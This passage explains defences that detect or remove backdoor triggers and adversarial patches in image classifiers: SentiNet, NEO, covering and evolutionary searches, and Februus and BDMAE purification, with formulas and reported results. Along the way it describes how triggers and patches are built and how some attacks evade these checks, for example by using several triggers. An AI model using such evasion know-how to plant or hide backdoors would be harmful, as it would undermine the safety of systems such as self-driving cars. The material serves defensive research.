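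A high $F$ is not enough to convict a region, though. Suppose the candidate is most of a bus. Pasting it produces pictures that mostly show a bus, and "bus" is then the right answer. SentiNet needs to know how much of the change comes from the region simply hiding what was there before. It fills the mask with an inert pattern $s$, normally random noise, pastes this onto the same clean pictures $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and averages the confidence:

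$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j f_j\big(m\,s + (1-m)\,z_i\big)$$

This step uses only the classifier's confidence, not the label it gives. $C$ stays high when the noise covers a small area, because the objects are still easy to recognise, and falls when the noise covers most of the picture, because little of the objects is visible.

For a given inert pattern, $C$ depends only on the shape and position of the mask, because the noise has replaced the region's content. If two regions have the same mask but one has a much higher $F$, its content must be the reason.

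Three invented regions show how the scores work together: a trigger covering 3% of its image, a shop sign with the same outline as the trigger from a clean street scene, and a bus covering 60% of a clean image.

Noise over 3% of a picture might hide a decisive detail in 4 of the 100 test pictures, where the confidence drops to 0.4, and leave it at 0.9 in the other 96. Then

$$C = 0.04 \times 0.4 + 0.96 \times 0.9 = 0.88$$

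for both the trigger and the shop sign. Noise over 60% might leave the object recognisable in only 20 pictures, with a confidence of 0.8, and reduce it to 0.2 in the other 80, so that

$$C = 0.20 \times 0.8 + 0.80 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Suppose that when SentiNet pastes the regions themselves onto other pictures, the trigger causes the classifier to assign the trigger's label to 96 pictures, while the shop sign has the same effect with its own label on 3 and the bus on 85.

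| Region | Share that takes the label, $F$ | Confidence with noise, $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Small shop sign | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Large bus | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Only the trigger scores high on both $F$ and $C$. Pasting it onto other images changes the classifier's prediction for nearly all of them, yet it covers so little of each image that noise in its place would change almost none. Both measures are needed because the bus also scores high on $F$ and the shop sign also scores high on $C$.

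The control works only if the classifier responds weakly to the pattern. If the classifier assigned high confidence to any image containing noise, $C$ would be high for masks of any size. The defender can test a pattern before using it, or compute a pattern by adjusting pixels until the classifier's confidence in every class is low. Chou and colleagues also tried a checkerboard, to which the face network responded only weakly.

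### A boundary drawn from clean pictures

The defender still has to decide how high the scores must be to indicate an attack. With examples of attacks, the defender could easily train a second classifier on the two scores, and Chou and colleagues note that a simple curve separates the two groups in their data. But the carmaker has never seen the trigger, and a boundary fitted to one attack might not work for another.

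SentiNet fits its boundary using only clean pictures. The defender runs the procedure on a collection of them and plots each as a point, with $F$ on the horizontal axis and $C$ on the vertical. The top right of the plot stays nearly empty, because a harmless region that changes many labels usually does so by being large, and a large region has a low $C$. The defender then divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest points in each, and fits a curve through them.

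A few clean points will still lie above the curve. SentiNet measures how far these points are from the curve and uses those distances to set a tolerance $t$. It flags a new image if the image's point lies above the curve and more than $t$ away from it.

Suppose the clean pictures give the curve

$$g(F) = 0.92 - 0.6F^2$$

and a tolerance of 0.02. For the shop sign, $g(0.03)$ is 0.92, and its $C$ of 0.88 is below that. For the bus, $g(0.85)$ is 0.49, well above its 0.32. For the trigger, $g(0.96)$ is only 0.37, while its $C$ is 0.88. The nearest point on the curve is 0.36 away, eighteen times the tolerance, so SentiNet flags the picture.

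The curve describes how harmless regions behave, and calculating it involves no attack. Any region far outside it is suspicious, regardless of its colour, its shape or how the attacker produced it. The 2020 version describes the same idea as a one-class classifier, which learns what a single category looks like and rejects everything else. A strong trigger is easier to catch than a weak one because a trigger that works more reliably has a higher $F$.

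SentiNet's curve depends on the clean collection. If the carmaker fits it to pictures taken in daylight and the car then drives at night, harmless regions may produce scores outside the range the curve allows. The curve is also specific to one classifier and one inert pattern, so it must be fitted again if either changes.

### Detection results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had made public. Two contained backdoors and one did not.

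Chou and colleagues used Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, in the version with a yellow flower as the trigger. They cropped 145 stop signs from a collection of American road scenes and added the flower just below the word "stop". The network is an object detector, which normally locates signs in a scene before classifying them. To use it as a plain classifier, they placed each cropped sign on a larger blank image and gave the network the sign's location.

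SentiNet tested the face network on 400 photographs from a public collection of faces, with the square trigger of Liu and colleagues added to each. The network classified 368 of them as A.J. Buckley.

The third network was an ordinary VGG-16 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Chou and colleagues attacked it with an adversarial patch that makes classifiers label pictures as "toaster". The patch covered about 25% of each picture, at a random position, and succeeded on 338 of 400 pictures. They also tried putting two slightly smaller patches on opposite sides of each picture, and this attack succeeded 369 times.

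The true positive rates below cover only the images on which the attack worked. The false positive rates come from 145 clean stop sign images for the road-sign network and 400 clean images for each other network. The inert pattern was random noise except where the table lists a checkerboard.

| Network and attack | Attacked pictures | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, flower trigger | 130 | 85.1% | 13.1% |
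| The same, without subtraction | – | 85.6% | 23.4% |
| Faces, square trigger | 368 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, without subtraction | 368 | 87.8% | 0.8% |
| The same, with a checkerboard | 368 | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 338 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| The same, without subtraction | 338 | 98.5% | 5.0% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 369 | 99.2% | 4.8% |

On the face network, SentiNet missed 3 of the 368 triggered pictures and raised one false alarm in 400. Without the subtraction, it missed 45. This fits the explanation that the heatmap for Buckley covers the face as well as the trigger. A mask that large hides most of any portrait it is pasted onto, so its $C$ is low and the triggered picture ends up among the harmless large regions. The checkerboard and the noise gave almost the same results, which is some evidence that the choice of pattern matters little.

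The subtraction made almost no difference for the toaster patch. ImageNet classifiers should be able to predict "toaster" from the patch alone, so the first mask was presumably tight enough already.

The road-sign results are much weaker. SentiNet missed about 15% of the 130 triggered signs and flagged 19 of the 145 clean ones, about one in eight, which is too many false alarms for use in a car. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse heatmaps and the low resolution of the pictures, some only about 30×30 pixels. The heatmap comes from a layer that Gu and colleagues list as a 6×6 grid, so each cell is a sixth of the sign wide. A mask made of such cells cannot follow the outline of a small flower. It either cuts off part of the flower, which lowers $F$, or includes a good deal of the sign, which lowers $C$. Both errors bring the triggered picture's $F$ and $C$ closer to those of clean pictures.

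The small number of classes may have contributed too. Chou and colleagues drew the test pictures for this network equally from its three classes, so about a third of them already belonged to the suspected label before SentiNet pasted anything onto them. The published algorithm counts every picture that ends up with the label $y$, so even an inactive region would have an $F$ of around 0.33. With 1,000 classes, its $F$ would be near zero. Using only test pictures from other classes would avoid the problem.

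The subtraction reduced false alarms on road signs from 34 to 19 but did not improve detection. One would expect this if the subtraction removed the lettering and borders of clean signs from the masks but could not sharpen the outline of the flower.

The tests cover one trigger on each of two backdoored networks. Chou and colleagues say they used an object detector because few poisoned networks were available at the time. With only two cases, the tests do not show whether the excellent result on faces or the mediocre one on road signs is typical.

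Failed attacks do not appear in the table because the classifier gave those images a label other than the attacker's, and SentiNet examined only the regions that led to that label. Chou and colleagues suggest also testing the second most likely class, which would reveal a trigger that narrowly failed and alert the defender to the attempted attack.

### Adversarial patches

The ImageNet network had no backdoor, but SentiNet still detected the toaster patch nearly every time because of how attackers make such patches.

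Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, start with a network whose weights are fixed and search for pixels that exploit them. Let $A(p, z, l, t)$ be the picture $z$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. They choose the patch

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,t,\,l}\big[\log f_c\big(A(p, z, l, t)\big)\big]$$

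where $c$ is the class they want and the average runs over many pictures, transformations and locations. Averaging over pictures forces the patch to work whatever is in the background, so the attacker does not need to know the scene. In their demonstration, the network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the printed patch next to the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

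This formula nearly describes the overlay test. The attacker pastes the patch onto random pictures to raise the probability of class $c$, and SentiNet does the same to count how often the network answers $c$. Any patch that does well by the attacker's measure will therefore almost inevitably have a high $F$. A backdoor trigger also has a high $F$, but because the attacker changes the network to suit the pattern instead of fitting the pattern to the network. SentiNet measures only the effect, so it cannot distinguish a trigger from an adversarial patch, and it does not need to.

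Brown and colleagues also pasted a picture of a real toaster onto the same kinds of scene as a control, and it was far less effective than the patch at the same size. They suggest that a classifier trained to give one label per picture learns to pick out the most prominent item, and that the patch is much more prominent to the network than any real object. The toaster result supports the premise that small natural regions rarely take over a prediction. It is better evidence than Chou and colleagues' general argument, though it concerns only one object.

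Gradients can miss two patches when either one alone is enough to produce the label, but in the test with two patches, Grad-CAM highlighted substantial parts of both in 97.4% of the images. Grad-CAM uses the class score before the network turns it into a probability, and that score can keep rising after the probability is close to one. SentiNet then pastes both patches together as a single region in two pieces, so it needed no modification to handle them.

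All of these attacks were digital. Chou and colleagues also tested a printed patch and reported that SentiNet detected it with high reliability. This result matters because physical attacks were the reason for concentrating on small regions. They did not run a comparable test with a physical backdoor trigger such as the Post-it note.

### Tests by other researchers

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet on an attack its designers had not considered, in which the network is clean and the backdoor is in a visual prompt. A visual prompt is a set of extra pixels, often a frame around the picture, trained so that an existing network can do a new task without any change to its weights. If a user downloads the backdoored prompt and adds it to every picture, the network outputs the attacker's label whenever the trigger is also present.

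The experiment used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of four pre-trained networks. It also tested STRIP, the blending method, on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

| Pre-trained network | Triggers SentiNet missed | Clean pictures SentiNet flagged | Triggers STRIP missed | Clean pictures STRIP flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 9.2% | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 3.65% |
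| Instagram | 1.0% | 11.3% | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 9.1% | 1.35% | 1.15% |

SentiNet flagged about 10% of clean images on every network. That is close to the rate for road signs and far above the 0.3% for faces, which suggests that the face result was unusually favourable. STRIP did better in nearly every comparison and does not need to find the trigger.

In every case SentiNet missed, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. SentiNet then pasted the wrong region onto the clean pictures, and that region had no effect because it didn't contain the trigger. No choice of boundary can fix this, because the overlay test only examines the region the heatmap selects. A better way of finding regions might help, and Chou and colleagues name improved heatmaps as the obvious next step.

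Even when *Demon in the Variant* (2019) gave SentiNet the exact trigger region on German road signs, the overlay test failed to detect a backdoor designed to evade this kind of check.

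## Covering parts of an image and watching the prediction

SentiNet needs gradients to find a suspect region, so a defender with only black-box access can't use it. The defender can instead use the covering test to search for the region, hiding one part of the image at a time until the label changes.

### NEO step by step

Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, turned this search into a defence called NEO, which appeared in a journal in 2022. NEO runs alongside a classifier that is already in use and needs only black-box access. It treats an incoming picture as follows:

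1. Find the picture's dominant colour.
2. Place a square block of that colour at a random position and classify the result. Do this 400 times and keep every position where the label changes.
3. Take one of these positions, copy the original pixels from under the block, and paste them onto clean pictures of the class that the covered picture received.
4. If enough of those pictures change their label, report a trigger. Otherwise try the next position.

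Suppose a stop sign has a sticker on it, and the network labels the image "speed limit". Covering the road or the pole with a block doesn't change the label, but covering the sticker changes it to "stop". NEO then pastes the pixels from under that block onto clean images of stop signs. If the network labels most of these "speed limit", the pixels contain a trigger, and NEO returns "stop" as the corrected label for the original image. The user can look at the pasted images to see what the trigger looks like.

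NEO finds the dominant colour by sorting the pixels into three groups with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts from three colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, replaces each colour with the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. NEO then uses the average colour of the largest group as the colour of the block.

The colour of the cover matters because a badly chosen one can reproduce the trigger or change the label by itself. The picture's dominant colour is unlikely to match a small trigger, and Udeshi and colleagues expect the covered picture to resemble the clean original. They checked this on face pictures with colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour. In 97.67% of cases, the covered picture was closer to the clean original than the triggered picture was. But a histogram ignores where the colours are,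 so a covered picture could pass this check and still have a grey block in the middle of a red sign.

The size of the block matters too. Take an image $W$ pixels wide and high, a square trigger of width $w$ away from the edges, and a block of width $b$. The block has $(W-b+1)^2$ possible positions, and $(b-w+1)^2$ of them hide the whole trigger, so a random placement succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{b-w+1}{W-b+1}\right)^2$$

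On a 32×32 image with a trigger 4 pixels wide, a randomly placed 6-pixel block covers the whole trigger once in 81 tries on average, and 400 tries have a 99% chance of covering it at least once. A 4-pixel block would have to land exactly on the trigger, so the chance in 400 tries would be only 38%. Udeshi and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 tries on average to hide almost all of a trigger that occupies up to 10% of the image.

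### Confirming a suspicion

Step 3 is SentiNet's overlay test, except that the clean pictures all come from one class. This helps with triggers that work on only one class. Udeshi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger succeeded on 92% of automobiles but only 47% of other pictures. NEO could not detect the attack when it drew its clean pictures from all classes, but it caught 91 of 100 triggered pictures when it drew them from the class predicted after covering, here automobiles. They report that neither STRIP nor Neural Cleanse detects such triggers.

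NEO has no inert pattern as a control. Its protection against false alarms is the threshold in step 4, which the defender sets using clean pictures. The defender cuts a random patch the size of the block from a random picture, pastes it onto 1,000 others, and records the share whose label changes. After ten rounds with different patches, the average share is $R$, and the threshold $\tau$ must satisfy

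$$R \ll \tau < 1 - R$$

If random patches changed 5% of labels, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 would both qualify. Udeshi and colleagues used 0.8 for road signs, 0.475 for faces and 0.9 for digits. They acknowledge that the rule gives only a range, not the best value within it.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, object that random patches are the wrong comparison. A random patch often shows only sky or the edge of a sign. Patches reach the confirmation step because hiding them changed the label, so on a clean picture they tend to contain something important, like the digits on a speed-limit sign. They probably change more labels than random patches, so a threshold based on random patches may be too low for them.

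This is a good objection, although a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 leaves a lot of room for error. A defender could answer the objection by running the search on clean pictures and basing the threshold on the patches that pass step 2. SentiNet similarly fits its boundary to suspect regions from clean pictures.

### Results on streams of pictures

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, Liu and colleagues' face network, and a digit network that they backdoored themselves. For each network, they prepared a stream of 500 pictures in which 50 pictures, at random positions, contained the trigger. The table shows the rates after covering alone and after the confirmation step.

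| Network | True positives, covering alone | False positives, covering alone | True positives, confirmed | False positives, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 80% | 3.33% | 76% | 1.77% |
| Faces | 86% | 8.67% | 86% | 0% |
| Digits | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On faces, confirmation removed all 39 false alarms and no correct detections. On road signs, it removed 7 of 15 false alarms but also rejected 2 of the 40 triggers that covering had found. Udeshi and colleagues attribute the perfect score on digits to the simplicity of the pictures, which are black and white and have their content in the middle, while the trigger is usually at the edge. Each stream has 50 triggered pictures, so the gap between 76% and 86% is five pictures.

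A larger experiment measured how often the corrected label was right. Without a trigger, the network classified 92% of 547 stop sign pictures correctly. When Udeshi and colleagues added a trigger to every picture, accuracy fell to between 2% and 5%, depending on the trigger. NEO raised it to 74% for the yellow square, 81% for the flower and 76% for the bomb. On 2,622 faces, accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger, 6.4% with it, and 73.6% after NEO. NEO therefore restored almost all of the lost accuracy on faces, but left accuracy on stop signs 11 to 18 points below its original level.

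NEO also worked on two variations of the attack. When the trigger was half transparent, it detected all 100 triggered digits and 86 of 100 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures. With two triggers that had different target classes, it detected all the digits and 88 of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

Independent results are much worse. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran many attacks and defences on one platform. At a false positive rate of 5%, NEO caught only 23% to 36% of triggered inputs for most attacks and 64% for one, though it did better with larger triggers. Some of the attacks break NEO's assumptions, for instance by using a reflection across the picture as the trigger. But the rates were low for most attacks, so NEO's own tests probably favoured it.

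### The assumption of a fixed position

NEO runs its random search only until it confirms the first trigger. It then saves the trigger's position and covers only that spot in every later image. If the label changes, it runs a confirmation step. This relies on the trigger appearing in the same place in every image.

The assumption that the trigger stays in the same position holds for digits with a square stamped near the corner. It roughly holds for a sticker under the word "stop" if another program first crops the sign out of the scene. In the carmaker's raw camera images, though, the sign and its sticker move across the frame as the car approaches. NEO would cover a piece of road where the sticker used to be, the prediction would not change, and NEO would accept the wrong label.

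If NEO wrongly flags part of a clean image as a trigger at the start, it saves that position, and the published algorithm has no step for revising it. From then on, NEO checks the wrong spot and misses real triggers elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is to search each image from scratch. This multiplies the computation and gives each clean image 400 chances of being flagged as suspicious instead of one, so the method depends much more on the confirmation step.

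### Covering the hottest spot

A heatmap can replace the random search if the defender has white-box access. Subramanya and colleagues did this in 2022 for vision transformers, where heatmaps had clearly highlighted the trigger. Their defence computes a heatmap for the predicted class, puts a black square over the hottest spot, classifies the picture again, and keeps the second label. The method does not check whether a picture contains a trigger, so it needs no threshold or clean pictures, but it also covers part of every clean picture it classifies.

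*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the defence but refines how it chooses the area to cover. The defence now adds up the heatmap within a sliding window and covers the window with the highest total, so a single bright point matters less. The table shows the paper's results for the same hidden 30×30 trigger as in 2022. The last three networks are transformers or use attention. Each figure averages ten attacks with different pairs of classes, such as "mountain bike" to "iPod".

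| Network | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

The defence slightly raises attack success on the ResNets. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points, presumably because the square often lands on the object. The overlap between the square and the trigger was 0.04 for ResNet50 and 0.47 for ViT-Base. Two other heatmap methods for convolutional networks did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet18.

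On the transformers, the defence often restored the correct answer as well. ViT-Base correctly classified an average of 21% of triggered pictures before covering and 66% afterwards. Results varied widely between attacks. For one pair of classes, attack success fell from 84% to 6%, but for the mountain bikes it fell only from 68% to 30%.

The black square in these tests was the same size as the trigger, because Subramanya and colleagues assume that the defender roughly knows the trigger's size. They also tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide on the 30-pixel trigger. The matching size worked best, but every size made the attack succeed less often than it did with no defence, and accuracy on clean pictures varied little.

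The 2024 version gets better results by covering parts of pictures during training as well. In the best variant, the network trains without the image patches that the heatmap marks as most important, so it learns to depend less on any small region. After the covering test, attack success was 8%, and accuracy on clean pictures from the attacked class was 83%, compared with 73% for the ordinary network. The carmaker can't use this method because it receives the network already trained.

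Covering one spot is much less effective against a trigger spread across the image. In the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), covering one spot reduced the success rate of a cartoon pattern blended into the whole picture only from 86% to 65%.

### Evolving a rectangle

Zhou and colleagues criticise NEO's search as well as its threshold. NEO places its block at random without using the results of earlier attempts, and the block size is fixed although the defender does not know how large the trigger is. Zhou and colleagues instead use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random candidates, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that score better.

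The search begins with a Grad-CAM heatmap. The algorithm draws a rectangle around everything above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, enlarges it a little, and searches inside it. Using the heatmap makes the method white-box in practice, although Zhou and colleagues say it only saves time and the search could work without it.

Each candidate $u$ is a smaller rectangle described by four numbers: the row and column of its top left corner, its height and its width. There are 40 of them. In every generation, the algorithm creates a variant of each candidate from the difference between two others, $u'$ and $u''$, chosen at random:

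$$v = u + 0.3\,(u' - u'')$$

If $u$ is (40, 50, 60, 60), $u'$ is (60, 70, 40, 40) and $u''$ is (50, 40, 50, 60), then $v$ is (43, 59, 57, 54), a slightly smaller rectangle further down and to the right. The offspring takes each of its four numbers from either $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, and it replaces $u$ if it scores higher. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score stops improving.

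The score combines the covering test and the overlay test:

$$\text{score}(u) = 1000\,c(u) + 1000\,p(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $c(u)$ is 1 if filling the rectangle with the picture's average colour changes the label, and 0 if not. The term $p(u)$ is the share of ten clean pictures that take on the original label when the rectangle is pasted onto them. The last term penalises larger rectangles, where $s(u)$ is the area of the rectangle and $S$ is the area of the picture.

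In a 160×160 picture with a trigger 40 pixels wide, a rectangle that fits the trigger exactly has an area of 1,600 pixels and a penalty of 100. If it passes both tests completely, it scores 1,900. A rectangle 80 pixels wide around the same trigger also passes both tests, but its penalty is 1,600, so it scores only 400. On a clean face, a 40-pixel rectangle might change the label when covered but have no effect when pasted, which gives a score of 900.

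Finally, the algorithm pastes the best rectangle onto clean pictures again and reports a trigger if the classifier gives more than half of them the original label. A change to another label does not count, unlike in NEO's pseudocode.

The size penalty is much weaker on small pictures because it can never exceed the number of pixels. On a 32×32 picture, a rectangle that covers half the area loses only 256 points, less than it gains if the prediction changes on three more of the ten clean pictures. A large piece of an ordinary sign could score well by covering most of the sign underneath, so that the classifier predicts the piece's label instead. Grad-CAM probably prevents this by restricting the search area, so it may do more than save time.

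Zhou and colleagues compared the two searches on three backdoored networks. The triggers were a 2×2 yellow block in the corner of German road signs, a trojan square on faces, and a round British flag at random positions on faces. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Network and trigger | No defence | NEO | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, yellow block | 99.97%, 99.18% | 73.69%, 12.93% | 99.97%, 0% |
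| VGG16, trojan square | 95.52%, 100% | 81.68%, 13.96% | 94.77%, 0% |
| MobileNet, flag | 93.30%, 99.39% | 72.11%, 7.21% | 93.10%, 0.72% |

The evolutionary search stopped nearly every attack and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. NEO reduced it by 14 to 26 points, which is hard to reconcile with the false positive rates of under 2% that Udeshi and colleagues measured. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the threshold and the random search. Another likely reason is that they ran a new search on each picture. NEO stopped most of the flags even though their position varied, which it could not have done by checking one saved position.

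The gap widened when a picture contained several flags. Attacks with two flags succeeded 43.8% of the time against NEO, and attacks with three succeeded 81.5% of the time. Neither succeeded against the evolutionary search. NEO runs the pasting test on a region only if covering it changed the label, and covering one flag doesn't change the label while another remains. The evolutionary score adds the results of the two tests, so a rectangle around a single flag can still get up to 1,000 points from pasting. When the flags varied in size from 10 to 50 pixels, attacks succeeded 9.67% of the time against NEO and 0.38% against the evolutionary search.

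The search needs enough candidates. With 10 rectangles instead of 40, 7% to 15% of attacks on the three networks succeeded. An accurate cut-out of the trigger can also help repair a network. Zhou and colleagues pasted it onto two clean pictures per class, retrained the networks on these with the correct labels, and reduced attack success to zero on all three.

### What the defender must know beforehand

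| Method | Trigger size | Trigger position | Gradients | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Small enough for the chosen block | Unknown, but the same in every image | Not needed | Some from each class, plus a set for the threshold |
| Blocking defence | Roughly known | Any | Needed | None |
| Evolutionary search | Any, if small | Any | Used to narrow the search | Ten |

The evolutionary search requires the least from the carmaker, who has the model file and some clean pictures. Someone who rents the classifier can use only NEO as published or the evolutionary search without its heatmap, a version for which Zhou and colleagues give no results.

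Newer covering methods drop some of these requirements by hiding many parts of the picture at once. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) removes some of the patches that a transformer receives and uses the resulting label changes to detect localized triggers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *BackdoorIDS* that this works poorly on convolutional networks. Their own method is for encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use. It divides the picture into a 16×16 grid and hides the cells one after another in random order. While the trigger is active, the embedding barely changes, because the rest of the picture has almost no effect on it, but it changes abruptly once enough of the trigger is hidden. On a clean picture, the embedding changes gradually.

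To detect the jump, Huang and colleagues multiply the average distance between the first five embeddings by a constant, then use the result as the radius for clustering all the embeddings. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, the method flags the picture as containing a trigger. A smaller constant catches more triggers but also flags more clean pictures. The method needs no clean images and no guess about the trigger's size or position, but it does need the embeddings, which a service that returns only labels does not provide.

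The method can miss very small triggers. Huang and colleagues stop after hiding three quarters of the cells, because beyond that point the predictions for clean pictures jump too. Since the cells are hidden in random order, a trigger that fits inside a single cell has a one in four chance of staying visible, in which case the prediction doesn't jump. A second run with a different random order would reduce the chance of a miss to one in sixteen.

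TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), also works without clean images or assumptions about the trigger's size and location, and it needs only black-box access. However, it rebuilds the suspect regions instead of blanking them out.

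## Removing a suspect region and rebuilding the image

If SentiNet flags a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it, the carmaker's software can discard the label "speed limit", but then it has no label to act on. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) point out in *Februus* that discarding an input is often not an option for systems that must react in time, such as self-driving cars. With an alarm alone, the sticker would no longer make cars mistake the stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but an attacker could still use it to make every passing car brake hard or hand control back to the driver.

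The alternative is to remove the suspect region and classify what is left, which researchers call input purification. NEO covers the region with a plain block, but a block can hide part of the object along with the trigger. Doan and colleagues found that removing regions without rebuilding them reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Their defence, Februus, therefore fills the gap with plausible content before passing the image to the classifier.

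Rebuilding the image also makes false positives less harmful. When a detector wrongly flags a clean picture, that picture becomes useless, but a purifier that removes a harmless patch of road and paints road back in does no damage. Februus can therefore treat every picture the same way, without determining whether it contains a trigger. The drawback is that Februus raises no alarm, so the carmaker might never find out that its supplier sold it a backdoored network. Comparing the classifier's labels before and after the repair would be an easy way to add an alarm. Abbasi and colleagues consider purification attractive for models already in use, but they warn that it takes time and produces false positives.

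### Painting over the hottest area

Februus looks for the trigger with a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, as SentiNet does, so it needs white-box access. It scales the heatmap to between 0 and 1, replaces the image regions above a threshold with grey, and fills them in with an inpainting network. The unmodified classifier then labels the result. Unlike SentiNet, Februus doesn't subtract the heatmaps of other classes or use an overlay test.

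A lower threshold removes more of the picture, which is more likely to remove the whole trigger but leaves the inpainting network more to fill in. Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task, removing as much as they could while losing less than 2% of accuracy on held-out clean pictures. The thresholds were 0.5 for Belgian road signs, 0.7 for faces and CIFAR-10, and 0.8 for German road signs. Measuring accuracy requires labelled pictures, but the inpainting network can train on unlabelled ones, which are much easier to collect.

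The inpainting network is part of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces pictures, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. Februus has two discriminators. The global one receives the whole picture and checks that the filled region fits the scene. The local one receives only the filled region, so it can detect a smudge that would hardly matter in the whole picture.

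The generator trains on clean pictures with grey holes of random size in random places, since nobody knows what the trigger will look like or where it will be. For a picture $x$, a hole $m$ and the completed picture $\tilde{x}$, the training minimises the average of

$$\big\|\,m\,(\tilde{x} - x)\,\big\| \;-\; \gamma\,\big(D_{\text{global}}(\tilde{x}) + D_{\text{local}}(m\,\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term measures the difference between the filling and the real content, which is known during training because the holes are artificial. The discriminators' outputs $D$ are higher for pictures that look real, so the second term rewards realistic fillings, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The generator never trains on triggered pictures, so it does not learn to paint the trigger back in.

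Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, German road signs (43 classes), Belgian road signs (62 classes) and the faces of 170 people. They digitally added triggers that could plausibly appear in a scene: a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
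| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 100% | 0.25% |
| German road signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Belgian road signs | 97.04% | 95.60% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Faces | 91.86% | 91.79% | 100% | 0.00% |

Februus stopped nearly every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.65 points. On a face network with several triggers, each with its own target class, it cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 0.04%. These are the best results of any method so far, though *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found Februus less effective on deeper networks.

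### Finding the trigger by restoring the picture

Sun and colleagues instead propose BDMAE, a defence that needs only the labels the classifier returns. It doesn't need clean pictures because it uses a ready-made masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that other researchers trained on ImageNet to fill in missing parts of pictures. The autoencoder cuts a 224×224-pixel picture into a 14×14 grid and can usually restore the content even when 75% of the cells are missing. BDMAE enlarges smaller pictures to fit and shrinks them again afterwards.

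This helps with a weakness of the covering test. NEO has to keep its block small to avoid hiding the object, but a small block may leave part of the trigger visible. The autoencoder can hide three quarters of the picture at once and usually still rebuild the object from the remaining cells, which contain no clues for rebuilding a sticker unrelated to the scene.

BDMAE works in five rounds. In round $o$, it draws five random masks $m_{o,1}, \dots, m_{o,5}$, each hiding 75% of the cells, and the autoencoder restores the hidden cells under each mask. The five resulting images $\tilde{x}_{o,i}$ mix restored and original cells. BDMAE uses them to compute two scores for every cell.

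The first score measures how much the restoration differs from the original. BDMAE averages the restored cells from the five pictures and ignores the original ones, which produces a picture $\tilde{x}_o$ without a single original pixel. It chooses the masks so that every cell gets restored at least once. The score is

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{o=1}^{5}\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, \tilde{x}_o)\big)$$

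where SSIM is a standard measure of similarity between two pictures. It compares small windows at the same position in both:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical windows have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If the autoencoder replaces a yellow sticker with the red of the sign, the similarity there is low and the score is high.

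The second score measures how often hiding a cell goes together with a change of label:

$$S_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{o,i} m_{o,i}\,\big[\text{label}(\tilde{x}_{o,i}) \neq \text{label}(x)\big]$$

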